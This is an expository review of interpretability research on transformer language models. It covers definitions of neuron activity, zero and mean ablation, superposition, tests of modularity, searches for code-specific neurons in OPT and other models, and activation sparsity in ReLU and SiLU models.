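# Which parameters of a language model are active on which inputs, and what this shows about modular structure

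## What it means for a parameter to be active

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It does this using parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A model usually has billions of them. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly built blocks. Researchers who study trained transformers often find that, on any one input, many of the parameters have little effect on the output. Some take this as evidence that a model contains modules, meaning parts that do separate jobs. If a model's knowledge of chemistry were in a module, a developer could delete that module and keep the rest, or run it separately with a fraction of the computation.

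Ambiguity in the terms "active" and "modular" makes it harder to infer modules from little-used parameters. A parameter has the same value on every input, so "active" needs a definition, and which parameters count as active depends on the definition used. "Modular" can refer to several claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. Each block of the transformer adds something to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the hidden state after block i is

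r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the block's attention layer and m(i) is the output of its feed-forward layer. After the last block, the model converts the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For token i, a head computes a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ. In this sum, xⱼ is the hidden state of token j, W_V is a matrix of weights, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token j receives. The head computes these shares by comparing hidden states using two more weight matrices, then applying softmax so that the shares are positive and add up to 1.

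The feed-forward layer processes every token separately. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the plain form, which with x as a column vector is

FFN(x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

The matrix W₁ turns the hidden state x into a longer intermediate vector, the activation function f changes each entry of that vector, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. Older models often use ReLU for f, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Most recent models have a gated form, which Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, write as

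FFN(x) = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ f(W_g x))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The hidden state is multiplied by two matrices, W_g and W_u, instead of one. The gate f(W_g x) scales each entry of W_u x, and W_d then maps the result to the output.

A neuron is one entry of the intermediate vector, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. Its activation is the value of that entry on a particular input. Each neuron's column of outgoing weights is multiplied by its activation, and the layer's output is the sum of the results. Even DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model by current standards, has 8,960 neurons in each feed-forward layer and 250,880 in all.

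### Four meanings of "active"

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that fixed weights can have exactly zero effect on a computation. The weights may respond only to directions at right angles to the current hidden state, so the multiplication gives zero. Or the input to a ReLU neuron may be negative, so the neuron's value is zero and its outgoing weights multiply zero. Most recent models, however, use the smoother activation functions SiLU and GELU, and Szatkowski and colleagues point out that these models have many values near zero but no strict zeros. In these models, activity is a matter of degree and depends on what one measures.

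The size of a neuron's value is the easiest measure of its activity, but it leaves out the outgoing weights. Suppose one neuron has the value 6 and an outgoing weight of 0.01, while another has the value 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 4. The first is twelve times as active by this measure, but it adds only 0.06 to the hidden state, while the second adds 2, more than thirty times as much. Even a large addition may have no effect on the model's output, since later layers may be insensitive to it or cancel it.

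A second definition avoids this by counting a part as active on an input if ablating it (overwriting its value with zero or an average) changes the output. This comes closest to what people usually mean by a part "being used", but it fails when parts can substitute for one another. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes min(1, a + b) from two inputs, a and b. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter, even though setting both to zero changes the output to 0.

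Something similar happens in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, these heads help the model complete it with "Mary". The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating the three main heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

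Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that such parts are always active and oppose the main signal, and that removing the signal only removes what they were opposing. They found this pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit. On either account, ablating one part at a time understates how much that part matters.

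The effect of removing a single neuron may be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in the DeepSeek model mentioned above while it worked through school mathematics problems. The median effect of one neuron on the model's loss (its prediction error) was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding noise alone could produce. Effects became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, and a group's effect could not be predicted by adding up its members' separate effects. In all 50 groups that Mishra examined, that sum was negative, which implies that removing the group would lower the loss, but removing the neurons together raised the loss in 90% of the groups.

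Mishra's finding describes typical neurons, and there are exceptions. Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge statements true or false, and set one neuron to the value it would have had on the opposite statement. This cut the model's combined margin for the right verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67. The result is compatible with Mishra's because Ahmad and colleagues searched specifically for influential neurons and measured a narrow task.

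Ablating every neuron separately is also slow, since it takes one run of the model per neuron for each input. A third definition therefore uses an estimate of the effect of ablation. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's value is the rate at which the output changes as that value changes, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by a change in its value gives an estimate of that change's effect on the output. For ablation to zero, a neuron with value v and gradient g has an estimated effect of −v × g. The same calculation for a single weight gives its parameter activation score.

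The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate. In the min(1, a + b) example, a small change in either input does nothing at a = b = 1, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is zero even for removing both. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found the same fault in attention. When one token receives nearly all of a head's attention, the softmax is flat, so gradient estimates miss parts that matter.

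Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how much gradient estimates differ from the effects of real interventions. For the five parts with the largest true effects in each test, the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, went from 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task to 68.7% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. Gradient estimates seem good enough for listing candidates, but supporting a claim that a particular part matters requires ablating it.

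The fourth definition applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small learned layer, the router, chooses a few sub-networks (experts) to run for each token. An expert is active if the router selects it. An unselected expert does not run, so it contributes exactly nothing to the computation for that token, though a selected expert may also contribute very little.

### Zero and mean ablation

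Ablation replaces a part's value with another, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Zero ablation uses zero, while mean ablation uses the part's average value over some collection of inputs.

If a neuron's value is 5 on every input, it carries no information about the text, but training has adjusted the later layers to that constant. Zero ablation removes the 5 and may do a lot of damage, while mean ablation leaves the value unchanged and does none. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) generalizes this by splitting a part's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model can run with the part switched off, while mean ablation tests whether the model needs what the part computes about the specific input.

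Setting a part of the model to zero may also add a signal instead of removing one. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value on a scale where +1 is the part's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite input, and 0 is the midpoint between the two. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the distinction. An experimenter who sets it to 0 to silence it instead sends a strong signal for "false", because a value of 0 falls at −3 on the scale for the true statement, three times as far from the midpoint as the neuron's value on the false statement.

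In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this kind of damage spoofing and call the loss of the information itself deletion. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that harms the model least, a method they call optimal ablation. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median part did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero-ablating a typical part came from the replacement value.

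That figure may be high for newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much accuracy models lost on grammar tests under zero and mean ablation. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance on school mathematics by similar amounts under the two methods, 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

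Resampling, a harsher method, replaces the part's value with one from another input. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the entries in the attention heads' outputs in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with mean ablation, to 48.0% with zero ablation, and to between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampling from random inputs. The same entries can therefore look moderately or extremely important depending on the method. A finding that holds under both zero and mean ablation is more trustworthy than one based on a single method, particularly in a model whose average activations are far from zero.

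### Superposition

Ablations are harder to interpret when a neuron stands for more than one thing, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. A "feature" is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers often picture it as a direction in the space of hidden states or activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any further features must overlap with others (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

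*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in two dimensions. Two neurons could represent the colours as directions spaced evenly around a circle: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each colour is the dot product of the neurons' values with that colour's direction. Pure red gives 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue, and a ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. The scheme works as long as the colours rarely occur together. If red and green are both present at full strength, each reads as only 0.5.

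Ablating the first neuron, by setting it to zero, removes red and reduces green and blue to 0.75 of their former strength. An experimenter who had called it "the red neuron" would find damage to every colour, even though the network keeps the three apart. So a failure to find modules among neurons does not rule out separate mechanisms that share neurons. It is hard to tell from the toy networks alone how much of this occurs in large models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would generalise.

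### Four tests of modularity

Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. That is a fairly weak requirement. A network could meet it without containing any part that one could cleanly remove, or run without the rest. The nine cases that follow therefore face four separate tests:

- Selectivity: the part is more active on one kind of input than on others.
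- Necessity: ablating the part harms performance on that kind of input, and harms it more than ablating a random set of the same size.
- Low damage elsewhere: the same ablation leaves performance on other inputs nearly unchanged.
- Ability to work alone: the part still does its job when one ablates the rest.

A part of a model can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the parts that matter in six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. When they searched among whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the sets they found were necessary for most of the tasks. But ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a different search method. The sets consisted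 largely of the same feed-forward layers, which are necessary for nearly everything the model does.

Searching among single neurons gave a much larger difference, 29.4 and 26.8 points with the two methods. A task's set contained the neurons that mattered in at least half of its examples. Another weakness of these sets was that they included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example. It is hard to call a group of neurons the module for addition if most of the neurons the model uses on a given sum are outside it.

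Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found more support for modules in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they ranked neurons by a gradient estimate and ablated the top 0.1%. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains, and zero and mean ablation gave similar results. The separation was sharpest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4% within the domain and less than 0.5% outside it. It was much weaker for social reasoning, where the falls were 7.9% and 2.0%. This is good evidence that the neurons are necessary for their own domain and that removing them does little damage elsewhere, at least for domains this broad. However, ablation cannot show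 whether those neurons would work alone.

To test whether a part of the model is enough on its own, one has to keep that part and ablate everything else of the same kind. Arora and colleagues did this with sentences such as "The parents...", where the model must prefer "are" to "is". In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each token position at which it matters) and holding the others at their average values preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating the 200 instead removed almost all of that preference. But subject-verb agreement is a very narrow task, and holding the other neurons at their averages disrupts the model less than removing them would, so a set of neurons that passes this version of the test still falls short of being a piece of the model that one could run separately.

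## A 2022 search for modules in the OPT models

In 2022 a participant in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, looked for modules in language models by comparing their hidden states on different kinds of text. The participant worked under the researcher John Wentworth and published the results as *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*. The project used the OPT models, a family of transformers that Meta had released that year for outside researchers to study. It was motivated by the observation that living things seem to be modular at every scale, and by a guess that neural networks become more modular as they grow.

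### Two approaches the author set aside

Earlier researchers had looked for modules in a network's weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a point in a graph and each weight as a link, with the weight's absolute value as the link's strength. They then searched for groups of neurons with strong links inside the group and weak links to the outside. Like *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), they scored a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ by its normalised cut:

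n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all its neurons' links. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that goes to neurons outside the group.

Filan's team tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained some of these with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then removed up to 90% of the weights. With ten groups, 67% of the average group's link strength led outside the group. Shuffling the weights within each layer raised this to 74%. All ten networks scored better than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so the structure is real, but the groups are far from separate.

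A related measure is the Q-score, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives as

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between points i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of point i's links, and m is the total strength of all links in the graph. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q measures how much more link strength lies inside the groups than would be expected from random wiring.

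The OPT study calls the Q-score a decent measure but finds no good way to apply it to attention. Two neurons in a simple network are linked by a fixed weight, whereas one token's influence on another in a transformer depends on attention shares that the model recomputes for each text. The graph also grows with the number of tokens. A graph for a single token would be small enough, but it would leave out what attention does, because a lone token receives all the attention.

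A commenter on *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* argued that such graphs can mislead even for simple networks. Suppose two neurons always have opposite values, 1 and −1, and a third neuron takes both as inputs, with a weight of 2 on each. The graph shows two strong links, but the third neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0.

Researchers have since drawn graphs that include attention. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the points are GPT-2's 144 attention heads, and the links are selected channels through which one head can affect another. The grouping had five communities and a Q of 0.283. This Q is weak evidence by itself, because an algorithm that searches for the best grouping will find a Q above zero even in a random graph. Stronger evidence is that GPT-2's five induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what came after it earlier, fell in the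 same community in all ten runs.

The other approach was to look for a point in the network where only a few independent numbers get through, which should exist if modules pass short summaries to one another. The author looked for one by computing Jacobians for parts of OPT-125M. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes, and singular-value decomposition counts the independent directions in it.

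This fails for the whole model because each block adds its result to the hidden state it received, so a copy of the input always gets through. The author found no clear limit on the number of directions for single attention layers, but the first feed-forward layer had a limit of about 1,240 directions for a two-token input and 9,200 for 34 tokens. This limit probably has little to do with modules, because OPT uses ReLU, and a neuron at zero transmits no small changes, so the count falls when many neurons are at zero. Longer inputs were impractical because at 768 tokens the Jacobian would have had about 348 billion entries and filled 1.4 terabytes of memory.

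### Comparing hidden states

The author studied activations instead. One motivation was the idea that a language model first infers what sort of writer it is imitating and then simulates that writer, perhaps using different parts of the network for different writers.

The test used ten texts: four articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code, two of them from the Linux kernel. The author cut each text to 512 tokens, ran it through OPT-125M and OPT-2.7B, and saved the vectors at ten positions near the end (every fourth token from 475 to 511). This gave 100 vectors at each layer, both for the attention layer's output and for the hidden state after the whole block. The author then compared every pair by cosine similarity, which for vectors a and b is

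cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

The post gives the width of OPT-2.7B's hidden states as 2,048, but *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,560 for that model and 2,048 for OPT-1.3B. The post shows results for 32 layers and OPT-1.3B has 24, so the author seems to have tested OPT-2.7B and misstated its width.

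In OPT-2.7B, the attention outputs were nearly all alike in the first layer. Over the next few layers the similarity faded until only outputs from the same kind of text were alike. In the middle layers, even outputs at two positions in the same text had little in common. Towards the end the similarity returned, first within each text, then within each kind of text, and finally almost everywhere. OPT-125M showed a simpler version of this pattern. In both models, the hidden states changed more gradually. Similarity between different kinds of text decreased with depth, and patterns of similarity within each kind emerged.

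The machine-learning papers and the Linux code each formed a clear block of high similarity in OPT-125M's later layers. The Vox articles did not, although they come from one publication and presumably share a style. The author concluded that the similarity might reflect a text's topic more than its writer's style, which gave less support than hoped to the idea of simulated writers.

The most striking plot showed the value of a single entry of the hidden state, dimension 13, across all 32 layers of OPT-2.7B. The lines for different texts separated cleanly. But the author had looked at only a few of the 2,560 dimensions, chosen more or less at random, and others, such as 69 and 256, showed much weaker patterns. That the separation persists across layers is also less impressive than it looks, because a difference that arises early stays in the hidden state unless a later block removes it.

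### Why the result was inconclusive

The author found no strong evidence for or against modularity. Ten texts are very few, and positions from the same text are not independent samples. Shared vocabulary could also explain the blocks. Machine-learning papers repeat the same technical terms and code repeats the same keywords and brackets, so even a model without modules would have similar hidden states on texts of the same kind. The author could not rule out that simple mechanisms such as induction heads produced the blocks. Code and research papers may also have resembled one another partly because they were unusual for the model. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT on parts of the Pile, a large text collection, but not on its GitHub and arXiv sections.

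Cosine similarity treats a tiny vector and a huge one as identical if they point the same way, and a few very large entries can dominate it. The author later tried a version that preserves relative lengths and saw much the same patterns.

Different hidden states can come from the same weights, so even a perfect measure of their similarity would not have shown whether different inputs use different weights. For example, a layer that turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y) turns (1, 1) into (2, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, 2). The two inputs are at right angles, as are the two outputs, so each pair has a cosine similarity of zero, yet the layer used all four of its weights both times. The OPT results are therefore only indirect evidence of selectivity. Without ablations, they also do not show whether a group of parameters is necessary for a task, whether removing it would damage other abilities, or whether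 it can work alone.

Lucius Bushnaq suggested in a comment that a more direct approach would be to record which attention heads and feed-forward layers become more or less active on different topics. The author tried this on the attention heads of OPT-125M. Heads did not become active for particular kinds of text, and most of the differences in activity came from one unusually large entry in a head's output.

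The author also described a convincing test for a module, which was to remove every part of OPT except the part responsible for writing code and then prompt it with Shakespeare. If the remaining part were a real module, the model would continue the play with code. The author recognized that tampering with the final step, which turns hidden states into token scores, could fake this result while the model still processed Shakespeare internally.

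### Removing the ability to write code

An informal report, *LLM Modularity*, describes something close to this test. It pruned OPT and Galactica, another family of models from Meta, by setting selected neurons to zero, trying both to remove only code and to keep only code. The report scores the results from 0%, where both abilities decline together, to 100%, where one disappears before the other declines at all. Larger models scored roughly 65–75% for separating code from general text, but only 20–35% for separating Python from code in general. Keeping only code "hit a wall" even in larger models, perhaps because programmers write comments in ordinary English. The scores measure next-token accuracy, so they do not show whether the pruned model would respond to Shakespeare with code.

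Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed the method further. They gave each neuron the score

score = (average |activation| on code) / (average |activation| on other text + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1. The first goes sooner, even though the second is more active on code. They removed the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the pruned model, and repeated this until none were left.

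In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when pruning had reduced accuracy on the Pile by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 20%. This is good evidence that some neurons matter much more for code than for other text. But the losses grew fairly smoothly with pruning. If code had a sharply separated module, we would expect accuracy on code to collapse before accuracy on other text fell much.

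Feed-forward neurons were easier to separate than attention neurons. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on the Pile was 59.6 percentage points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B the two were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect dropout is the reason, because OPT's developers used it and Pythia's did not. That would fit the results of Filan and colleagues, whose networks formed clearer groups when trained with dropout, but OPT and Pythia differ in other ways too. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how quickly retraining would restore the lost ability, so they cannot say whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out as code.

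Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied a similar score to 19 kinds of text in Mistral 7B. For each kind, they removed neurons until next-token accuracy had fallen by about 20%, which meant removing 3.4% of the feed-forward neurons on average. Some of the side effects fell on related material, as one would hope. Removing the neurons selected for code left accuracy on most other kinds of text at 93–99% of normal, but accuracy fell further on the programming site StackExchange. Removing those for biology lowered scores on college biology questions to 75% of normal, and removing those for medical abstracts lowered scores on professional medicine questions to 62%.

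Other side effects are hard to explain if the model is modular. Removing the neurons chosen for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of normal, while removing those chosen for the proceedings cut it only to 78%. Removing the neurons chosen for code raised scores in abstract algebra to 118% of normal, but that subject has only 100 questions, so a few lucky answers could account for the rise.

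Pochinkov and colleagues also used the same method to choose neurons in an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Mistral. The overlaps between the sets for different kinds of text correlated with those in the trained model. They take this as a sign that some useful structure exists before training. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar tokens, and even random weights respond similarly to similar tokens. Training changed the overlaps considerably, often in sensible ways, but the selectivity score evidently still partly reflects the same kind of shared vocabulary that made the OPT study hard to interpret.

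### Graphs of neurons that matter together

A more recent use of graph clustering avoids some of the early objections. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) linked two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B if gradient estimates often identified both as important for the same prediction. The links therefore reflect what the neurons do on real text, across ten million prompts, rather than the size of the weights between them. The team then grouped the neurons into communities and tested each community by ablation on new prompts.

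One community consists of six neurons in six layers that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Ablating all six changed the model's predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 4.99. The team then ablated the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, keeping only the six and four "always on" neurons (those among the most important on more than 20% of prompts). The divergence was only 0.053. So the six are necessary, and they are enough within their own layers, though the attention layers and the other feed-forward layers were still running. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others compensated.

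Communities passed these tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method misses mechanisms that span several token positions, so the true share may be higher. Most of the communities they found are much narrower than the modules the OPT study looked for. An AI model classified 42.3% of them as completing common phrases, 19.5% as suppressing particular tokens, and only 9.0% as concerning a topic such as football or abstract algebra.

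## Most neurons contribute little to any one token

OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron that is inactive on a token has a value of exactly zero. Between 2021 and 2023, several teams counted these zeros in OPT and similar models and found that most neurons are inactive on any one token. Researchers call this activation sparsity. Newer models have hardly any exact zeros, but they work almost as well with many of their smallest activations set to zero. Some researchers take this sparsity as a sign that language models contain modules, but it is weak evidence.

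### Exact zeros in ReLU models

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, counted active neurons in T5, a family of ReLU transformers from Google. In the version with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The share of inputs that activated fewer than 3% rose with model size, from about 60% with 60 million parameters to 80% with 3 billion. Zhang's team wondered whether the layers had functional partitions like those of the human brain, and then sorted the neurons into groups.

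*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) tracked a T5 model through training. About half of its neurons were active at the start, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. By the end, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, with a range of 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of neurons active on each token but raised the number.

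Li and colleagues recorded T5's first layer on 409,600 tokens and found that every neuron was active at least occasionally. A few were active about half the time, and around 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. In T5, then, the average of 2.7% does not come from the same few neurons always being active while the rest never are.

### Dead neurons, token detectors and position neurons

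Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, legal documents and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were never active. These "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in this text. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, perhaps because it rescales its hidden states at a different point in each block.

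Deleting a dead neuron does no damage, but the neuron has no function, so it is not part of a module. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tested such deletions in a small six-layer model. After 5% of training, about 30% of the neurons were inactive on every token in a batch of 8,192, and they held these neurons at zero from then on. The model trained just as well without them, whereas holding a random 30% of the neurons at zero made its performance collapse. Some of the sparsity in ReLU models is therefore unused capacity.

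Other neurons in OPT have functions that are easy to describe. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens caused at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the times those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to variants of one word. One was active on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Its outgoing weights made "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely as the next token, and "school" less likely. More than 80% of the token detectors had outgoing weights that pointed away from their own tokens in this way. This is plausibly because the hidden state has to end up predicting the next token, so the model must remove the current one along the way. Voita's team found similar detectors for sequences of two or three tokens (n-grams).

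Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text and ignore what the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured how much a neuron's activity reveals about position:

I = (1/T) Σₜ [fₜ log(fₜ/f) + (1 − fₜ) log((1 − fₜ)/(1 − f))]

Here T is the number of positions, fₜ is how often the neuron is active at position t, and f is how often it is active overall. The result is zero for a neuron that is equally active everywhere, and log 2, or about 0.69, for one that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. The team's threshold was 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons responded to different ranges of positions and together covered all 2,048 positions.

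These neurons are highly selective, and the ten position neurons look like a small group with a shared function. But Voita and colleagues did not ablate them, so it is unclear whether the model depends on them. The token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model, and a detector for one word is much narrower than a module for programming or chemistry. Most of these detectors are in the first half of the network. Voita's team suggest that simple patterns, such as words, are few enough for some to have their own neurons, whereas the more abstract concepts of later layers are too numerous and have to share neurons.

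### Why current models have few exact zeros

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, found that 97% of the activations in OPT-6.7B were zero, compared with 1% in Falcon-7B and 0% in Llama-7B. Falcon uses GELU and Llama uses SiLU. One formula covers all three activation functions, at least approximately:

f(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, setting it to 1.7 closely approximates GELU, and raising it further brings the function closer to ReLU. For an input of −2, ReLU returns 0, but SiLU returns −2 × 0.12 = −0.24. SiLU returns exactly zero only if its input is zero, which almost never happens. In a gated layer, a neuron's activation is the SiLU output multiplied by a second number, so it is almost never zero either.

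Language models seem to perform nearly as well when many of their neurons output exactly zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activation functions in Falcon and Llama with ReLU and trained the models on another 30 billion tokens. The share of neuron activations that were zero rose to 94% in Falcon and 62% in Llama, while average accuracy on nine tests fell by 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points.

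Gated layers can also have exact zeros if ReLU computes the gate. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, in which an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were active. A few other recent models still use a form of ReLU, such as Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of that model's feed-forward activations are zero.

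### How many activations a current model can lose

In models without exact zeros, researchers have to decide which activations are small enough to ignore. Szatkowski and colleagues used a top-p rule, which keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are (8, 4, 2, 1, 1) and p is 0.75, the kept values must add up to at least 12 out of 16, so the rule keeps 8 and 4. It sets the other three to zero, a sparsity of 60%. With four equal activations and the same p, it would keep three, a sparsity of only 25%.

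The rule depends on how unequal the values are, so one extreme value can distort the result. For (1000, 1, 1, 1, 1), it keeps only the first value even at p = 0.99. Szatkowski's team suspect that such extreme values explain some unusually high sparsities in Gemma3-27B.

They applied the rule to every layer at once, tried a range of values for p, and measured accuracy on nine tests, including science questions, reading comprehension and trivia. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The values below are for neurons' activations. "Pretrained" models have only learned to predict text, while "instruction-tuned" models have had further training to follow requests.

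| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 60.0% |
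| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 68.8% |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with model size in Gemma and Llama but unevenly in Qwen, where it is higher in the pretrained 3B model than in the 32B one. Szatkowski and colleagues think this may be because Qwen's layers do not grow in proportion to its number of parameters. Instruction tuning usually raises critical sparsity in the larger Gemma and Llama models, but it raises it in some Qwen models and lowers it in others.

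The gate values alone were less sparse than the neurons' activations. In the pretrained Gemma3-27B, critical sparsity was 53.0% for the gate values and 74.1% for the activations. This makes sense because an activation is the product of two numbers and is small if either of them is.

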